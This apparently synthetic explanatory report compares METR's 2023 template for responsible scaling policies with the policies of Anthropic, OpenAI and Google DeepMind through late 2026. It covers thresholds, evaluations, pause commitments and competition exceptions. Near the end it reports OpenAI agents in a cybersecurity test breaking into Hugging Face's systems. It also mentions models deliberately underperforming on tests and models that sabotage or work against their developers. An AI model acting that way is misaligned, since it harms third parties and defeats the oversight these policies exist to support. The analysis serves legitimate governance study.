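# METR's "Key Components of an RSP" and the scaling policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

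## What METR asked a scaling policy to contain

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer states which AI capabilities it can handle safely and what it will do when its models exceed them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 under the title Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents under other titles. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, so anyone judging them needs a fixed standard.

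One such standard dates from the same month. ARC Evals was a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and it studied whether agents built on language models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. It later became a separate organisation, METR. On 26 September 2023 the team set out what a good policy should cover in a short post, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Anthropic's first policy had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September, according to the version list that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website. The post is therefore useful as a yardstick, but it isn't the source from which every company copied. (ARC Evals had been consulting with "several parties" before it published, so ideas may well have travelled in both directions.)

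METR used "scaling" to mean any step that takes a system's capabilities beyond what exists, including better tools, plugins, prompting and fine-tuning. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is training larger models on more data with more computing power. Under METR's definition, a developer can't get around its policy by giving an unchanged model better software.

METR wanted scaling policies to address the risk that AI models might become dangerous before developers had adequate protections, such as security against model theft, limits on use, and monitoring. In 2023 people disagreed sharply about how close that danger was. Some wanted a moratorium on AI development, while others thought it was too early to worry. METR proposed a conditional commitment that both groups could accept. A developer would test its models as it built them, stop if dangerous abilities appeared before the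 protections were ready, and otherwise continue. METR added that this works only if the tests are accurate enough.

### The five components

METR's list has five parts, which a reader can put to any policy as questions:

- Limits: which specific observations about a model's dangerous abilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be?
- Protections: which of the developer's current measures are necessary to contain a catastrophe?
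- Evaluation: by what procedure will the developer catch early warning signs promptly?
- Response: if a model passes a limit and the protections can't improve quickly, will the developer pause, and will it treat the dangerous model with enough caution in the meantime?
- Accountability: how does the developer make sure that it keeps its promises, how can outsiders check and criticise, and what prevents it from changing the policy in a hurry or out of sight?

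These five parts make up the template. METR also wrote a longer guide with sample language for each part, but this report compares the companies' policies with the post.

Companies usually express a limit as a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger protections. A pause is a halt to training or deployment until the protections are good enough. The word "specific" in the first question matters because no one could show that a developer had broken a general promise to look out for serious risks.

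### The bioweapons example

Some biologists had argued that language models might remove barriers that held back earlier bioweapons programmes. METR wrote that someone with enough expertise could probably already build a dangerous weapon. It worried that a future model would make that expertise common, for example by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail.

The limit here is a strong ability to give that kind of help, and the evaluation is a commitment to test for that ability. The protections have two parts, which apply at different times.

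Before it is safe to build such a model, the developer needs information security good enough to stop anyone stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Before anyone uses the model, the developer needs to ensure that no user, including its own staff, can get help with bioweapons from it. The developer can use measures such as usage restrictions, monitoring and training the model to refuse, but METR wanted "very high reliability" from them.

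The response depends on which protection is missing. Without the safeguards on use, the developer must not deploy the model, even internally. Without the security, it must protect the existing weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. A developer with both may continue. METR thought this was important because these abilities would probably come alongside very beneficial ones, for instance in medical research.

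In the example, security is supposed to come before the model, but a developer learns what a model can do largely by testing one that exists. METR's fallback, which is to protect the weights and stop further development, is for a developer that has already found out too late. This is why METR asks for early warning in its question about evaluations. If the tests detect a dangerous ability only once it has arrived, the security will come after the model that needed it.

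METR was also inconsistent about whom the weights must be protected from. It asked for confidence that "no malicious actors" could steal them, and a few lines later for security against theft by terrorists. The first standard also covers government intelligence services, which are far harder to keep out than terrorists. A policy has to choose between these standards, and the cost of complying depends heavily on the choice.

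The example leaves out accountability, which would cover who outside the company sees the test results and whether any of them can confirm that the security is as good as the company believes.

METR added a second example about models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, for which security might need to protect against the model itself as well as thieves. It thought no existing protections were close to adequate for some imaginable abilities. A policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed progress toward that ability.

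### The exception for competition

A pause by one careful company may achieve little if careless ones continue, and METR acknowledged that it could even make things worse. METR suggested that developers' policies include an exception allowing them to scale past their own limits in some scenarios. The exception would apply if a developer believed that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted the other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation.

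A developer that uses the exception must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so and that its own scaling is no longer safe. It must say clearly that the catastrophic risks are immediate and that its own systems contribute to them. It must keep testing for dangerous abilities and keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included.

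The exception therefore lets a developer proceed if it tells a government that its product is a catastrophic risk. Few companies would want to do that, which should stop developers from using the exception for convenience.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) later reserved the company's right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and assess that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It is much easier for a developer to say that the world is about as safe as before, as OpenAI's clause requires, than to declare that it has become unsafe, as METR's exception requires.

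Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked in 2023 for help with the framing of its post, recalled in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always said it might revise its policy to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitments were more binding.

### The argument of October 2023

Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. The forum's index page for the subject, elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), lists more than a dozen posts, including simeon_c's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

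The best-known defence of scaling policies was *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy. Campaigners were then calling for a pause in AI development. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a temporary pause presumably has in mind some condition for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. He argued that companies would also find such a policy easier to sign, because its strictest terms would bind only future models, and people give up future gains more readily than present ones. He hoped that governments would then turn the voluntary policies into hard regulation.

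Commenters under the post were not persuaded. One wanted companies to promise to run named tests for named abilities and to stop scaling at stated scores, and thought the existing policies were closer to "trust us". The same commenter noted that both METR and Anthropic allowed a company to break its commitments if it feared losing to a less careful rival, and considered this honest and probably right, but still a large loophole. The greater fear was that legislators would think the companies had the matter in hand, and that proposals for a moratorium or a licensing regime would look unrealistic by comparison.

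Another commenter objected to the name "responsible scaling policy" because it implies that scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will. Whether scaling should continue was what was in dispute. The commenter expected that, when it mattered, companies would interpret their policies in a way that let them keep scaling.

The two sides agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Hubinger distinguished tests of whether a model *could* do something dangerous, which careful engineering can make reliable, from tests of whether it *would*, which nobody yet knew how to do well. For models capable of taking control from people, Hubinger wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for later research to fill. The critics saw that gap as permission to keep building in the meantime. The two sides disagreed about whether a company would really stop if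 it reached the gap before research had filled it, and no argument in 2023 could settle that.

In the comments, the second critic suggested that a company publish two policies, a strict one that it would follow if others did the same and a weaker one that it would follow alone. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in February 2026, when it also removed its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

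METR edited the post on 26 October 2023 to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". According to a footnote, the edit responded to readers who worried that METR would seem to endorse such policies as a good replacement for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good replacement for an immediate pause that the world could achieve globally and reliably.

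METR also changed how it described scaling policies. In September it had called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between the two camps, while the edited text refers to their broad appeal. The September text described adopting a policy as a signal that a developer *will in fact* notice danger and react. In the edited text, adoption should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so. METR left the wording of the five components unchanged. It had corrected its claims about scaling policies, but the complaint that the policies themselves were too vague still applied.

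### METR's hopes, and the policies that followed

METR described a sequence of events that it considered realistic. Within a few months, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong first policy. Third parties would then compare the policies and look for weaknesses, while the developers learned from running the tests and improving their protections. Eventually several companies would have policies tested in practice, and governments writing regulation could draw on those policies and on the people who had carried them out. METR expected outsiders to ask for higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

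The first hope held up on timing. OpenAI had a policy by December 2023 and Google DeepMind by May 2024, though these dates don't settle whether either policy was "reasonably strong". Third parties then compared company policies, including METR itself, which surveyed them. Regulation also followed. Such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

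The companies use different terms. Anthropic's first policy tied each level of capability to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of required protections numbered by strictness. OpenAI has used two capability thresholds, High and Critical, since April 2025. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind calls a threshold a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

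Recent versions of Anthropic's policy add three more terms. Absolute risk is the total risk that a developer's models pose, and marginal risk is how much they add to the risk that other developers' models already pose. A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of its own models' risks, which it has committed since February 2026 to publishing every three to six months.

The date of any claim about these policies matters, because a claim that was true of one version may be false of the next. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Rijo found that Google DeepMind's April 2026 version was still its newest in late September, which agrees with the list that Google DeepMind publishes. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it now builds, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI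 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the company's newest model by the existing thresholds and linked to the April 2025 text.

| Company | Policy | First version | Later versions | Newest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 2.0, 15 October 2024; 2.1, 31 March 2025; 2.2, 14 May 2025; 3.0, 24 February 2026; 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
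| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | none before the newest | 15 April 2025 (still in use on 1 September 2026, with a rewrite under way) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 2.0, 4 February 2025; 3.0, 22 September 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

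## Where the thresholds lie and how models are tested against them

A scaling policy only covers the dangers it lists. If it has no threshold for cyberattacks, for example, it does not require the company to test models for them or to respond when a model becomes good at them. The three current policies all cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research, but they differ on most other dangers.

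| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None (dropped in 2026) | Under research | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Models that work against their developers | Threshold | Under research | Lower-tier threshold |
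| Persuasion or manipulation | None | None (dropped in 2025) | Threshold |

The gaps in OpenAI's coverage follow from its criteria for which dangers to track. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a danger only if there is a plausible route from AI to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, the harm must be impossible with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or beyond remedy. Persuasion, which OpenAI removed in the same revision, fits these criteria badly because manipulation is hard to measure and usually does its damage slowly.

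Unlike OpenAI's policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models "with high manipulative capabilities" that people could misuse to cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's rule excludes dangers that nobody knows how to test for, even though some of them could be large.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. This is the most surprising gap, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment. OpenAI's Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks in 2026. An Anthropic model with the same skill wouldn't cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy because of that skill alone.

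METR also wanted limits to be specific observations, but all three companies fall short of this. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Neither company states how much help is significant or meaningful. OpenAI does set a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines are useful because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could find every step small and never reach a limit.

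### The AI research threshold in three policies

The companies worry about a model that automates AI research because, although it isn't itself a weapon, it could make every other danger arrive sooner, perhaps faster than anyone can prepare.

Anthropic used to have two thresholds for this. In its 2025 policy, a model crossed the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The higher one was a model that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic has since replaced them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the threshold among the policy changes since February. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of these situations:

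- Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The acceleration test has three requirements. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research and with the fastest rate it has sustained under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend, if it continues, must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

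OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research. The sign would be either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace would have to last several months.

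Anthropic's threshold is twice the earlier rate of progress, and OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, is five times. The baselines differ, so the two can't be compared exactly, but a company could pass Anthropic's threshold by a wide margin and still be well below Critical. OpenAI's High threshold comes earlier and is harder to test, because someone would have to work out what a hypothetical assistant would have contributed to each researcher in 2024.

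Google DeepMind's thresholds are meant to identify when such abilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The February 2025 version of its policy set one threshold at a model that could accelerate AI development until progress ran substantially faster than historical rates, and another at a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind gave no number for "substantially", so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same data showed that a model had crossed the first threshold.

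### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, computing power grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not an 18-fold one.

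Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In the example, if computing power still grows only threefold a year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, took the calculation further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress would have to run two to three times as fast. Labour would have to speed up by more than that, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times because good ideas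 become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and called the figure very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff gave a number similar to Cotra's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they answered informal polls on Slack by choosing an emoji, and their average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's figure shouldn't carry much weight, because a toy model and an emoji vote could easily agree by chance. But the arithmetic does show that researchers who feel only twice as productive are probably a long way from Anthropic's threshold.

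### When the companies test, and how hard

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. The current policy has no such trigger. Instead, it requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed, so Anthropic decides when the 30 days begin.

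OpenAI commits to testing models during development and before deployment. It relies on evaluations it can run often and checks them with occasional deeper studies. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Waiting until external release is poorly suited to assessing the risks of automated AI research, since a company can use a model for that research without releasing it. Google DeepMind partly covers this by committing to manage risk throughout development.

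A weak test can miss an ability that a determined user would find, so how hard the testers try also matters. Google DeepMind is the most concrete about this. It seeks to give models suitable "scaffolding" (the tools and other software around a model) and extra computing time, so that the test reflects the systems people are likely to build. OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent" of a model's abilities. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI may find a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but does not define the phrase.

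Google DeepMind also has the clearest safety margin. It sets an "alert threshold" below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold. It may also update the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed to begin with, but it also allows the company to keep moving the threshold.

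For AI research, OpenAI's safety margin is the gap between its High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic's margin comes from the word "expect" in its threshold, which allows it to act on a forecast before AI research has accelerated. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

### Thresholds without a test

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The company therefore chooses how to measure a model at about the same time as it sees the result.

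A company also has a reason to read an unclear result in its own favour. Anthropic itself decides whether to declare a model past the AI research threshold, and doing so can oblige it to obtain external review and, in some circumstances, to delay development.

The evidence that a model is below a threshold has sometimes been thin. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that it didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it to agree. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic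 had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

Ordinary tests have also become less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to separate a strong model from a stronger one. METR had the same trouble with public models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Companies therefore had to look at the pace of their own progress, and most of that data is private.

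### From "less than a factor of 2" to a declared threshold

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July, on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI was a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

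METR saw the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

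METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns how fast capabilities are growing, and a company's progress can speed up before its models are able to cause a catastrophe. Zinner noted that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

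METR published a larger study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

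Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

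The error bars are too wide to distinguish an indicator value of 1.97 from 2.0, yet Anthropic's threshold depends on that difference. The baseline is also debatable. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was, and METR's comparison period isn't necessarily the "fastest rate of extended progress" that the policy requires.

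Cotra, who hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, read the public report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned towards thinking it hadn't, because they were judging the situation in July and Cotra was judging it in the autumn.

Outsiders would have struggled to see the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models ruled that out, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

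Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it didn't want confidential details to help other developers speed up. A safety-minded company should keep methods for faster AI research from its rivals, but doing so also serves its commercial interests, and outside readers can't tell how much each motive counted. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

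Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph in its filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and that it based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

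A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card (the published safety assessment) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff. The policy allows both statements because the acceleration test covers expected progress across models as well as what one model can do.

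The declaration is some evidence against the fear that a company will never admit to crossing a threshold that brings burdensome requirements. Anthropic could have waited for better data, but it chose the earlier trigger that its policy allows. However, it made the admission in a prospectus, where a company has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions kept METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

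## What protections are required, and whether the company will stop

Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The policy it followed until February 2026 would have required it to pause unless it had stronger protections in place by the time of the announcement. OpenAI's rules still require it to halt development at its highest threshold, and in August 2026 the company had to decide what that meant in practice.

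### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy was close to what METR had asked for. Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections for the next level of capability in place before its models reached that level.

According to GovAI, the 2023 policy had a narrow exception: Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required an imminent catastrophe, only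 a less careful rival at about the same level of capability, which is fairly ordinary in a competitive industry.

The commitment was also vaguer than it looked, because Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections that its more capable future models would need. In May 2025 it also narrowed its existing ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft.

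In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment altogether in version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously promised to bring the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

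Anthropic's second argument was that the threat of an expensive pause discourages a company from admitting that it has crossed a threshold. The November declaration fits this argument, because by then the admission no longer put Anthropic at risk of a pause, but it is a single case.

GovAI accepted that the collective-action problem is real but objected that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will hurt its reputation less. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act on the collective-action problem it cites. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't have that effect. GovAI also thought that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been doing more to advocate regulation, and that other companies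 might use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies. Anthropic could have made some promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but its view became more positive as it studied the new policy. It saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. It preferred the third because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It wrote that whether the change is good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

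This verdict rests partly on GovAI's belief that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, which would mean the promise Anthropic gave up had little value. If that belief is wrong, Anthropic gave up the only term in its policy that could have forced it to stop.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 lists Anthropic's own plans next to what it thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
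| --- | --- | --- |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; propose detection policies to governments | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
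| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Complete ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical AI development; test alignment; improve red-teaming; obtain outside review | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states and malicious insiders, including the chief executive, probably with security against state-level theft |

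The firmest commitment, in the first row, is Anthropic's promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections it already had in place. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rules about which trusted users can bypass them, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and a set of security controls. The plans for automated research are less firm. They draw on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company says "are not hard commitments".

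The biggest difference between the two columns is security. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security close to the research organisation RAND's Security Level 4, which protects against theft by state-level attackers. METR had asked for confidence that no malicious actor could steal a dangerous model. Anthropic used to present this level of security as its own future commitment but now only recommends it to the industry. Anthropic says that since November it has been at a threshold where it believes every developer should have such security, but it has not promised to have it itself.

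An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past its AI research threshold, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to build one. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic would delay until its protections were at least as good as theirs.

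Neither promise covers the case that worries Anthropic most, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing. Its commitment to delay when it is ahead is also easy to escape, because a company rarely has clear evidence of what its rivals are about to build.

### Marginal risk and METR's exception

Anthropic can also justify continuing by arguing that its marginal risk is low. If it relies partly on this argument and finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the Risk Report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's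 directors. Normally only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it.

METR's exception for competition was stricter than Anthropic's in most respects. METR wanted a developer to exhaust the alternatives first, while Anthropic only has to describe what it tried. METR also wanted the developer to warn state authorities directly. Anthropic instead promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks in its Risk Reports, which reach more people but leave it free to choose gentler words. But Anthropic requires its board's approval, while METR asked only that the developer inform its board.

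The most important difference is that a developer following METR's template stops by default unless it can meet the conditions for continuing, while Anthropic continues unless one of its two promises to delay applies. Anthropic's extra duties under the new rules also begin only once it has concluded that the absolute risk is high, which gives it a reason to conclude that the risk is lower. GovAI had a similar worry about the old exception, which it thought would tempt Anthropic to understate marginal risk.

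### OpenAI's duties at High and Critical

OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a model that reaches High, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. If the model reaches High for cyberattacks, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, before using it internally on a large scale. At Critical, the safeguards must also be sufficient during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

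In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what protections would be good enough for Critical, so it committed to "halt further development" until it had specified them. This is much firmer than anything left in Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI decides for itself what is good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The 2025 forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

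OpenAI's clause on competitors lets it lower its requirements because of a rival only if it remains more protective than that rival and shares information to prove it. Anthropic's marginal-risk rules lack this condition. The condition should slow a race to the bottom, though it requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI defended its release of Astra by arguing that the safeguards were sufficient, so it did not need the clause.

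### Astra, from warning to release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used a model earlier than Astra. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said this model already seemed to meet the Critical criteria, and the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, agreed. OpenAI never designated the model Critical.

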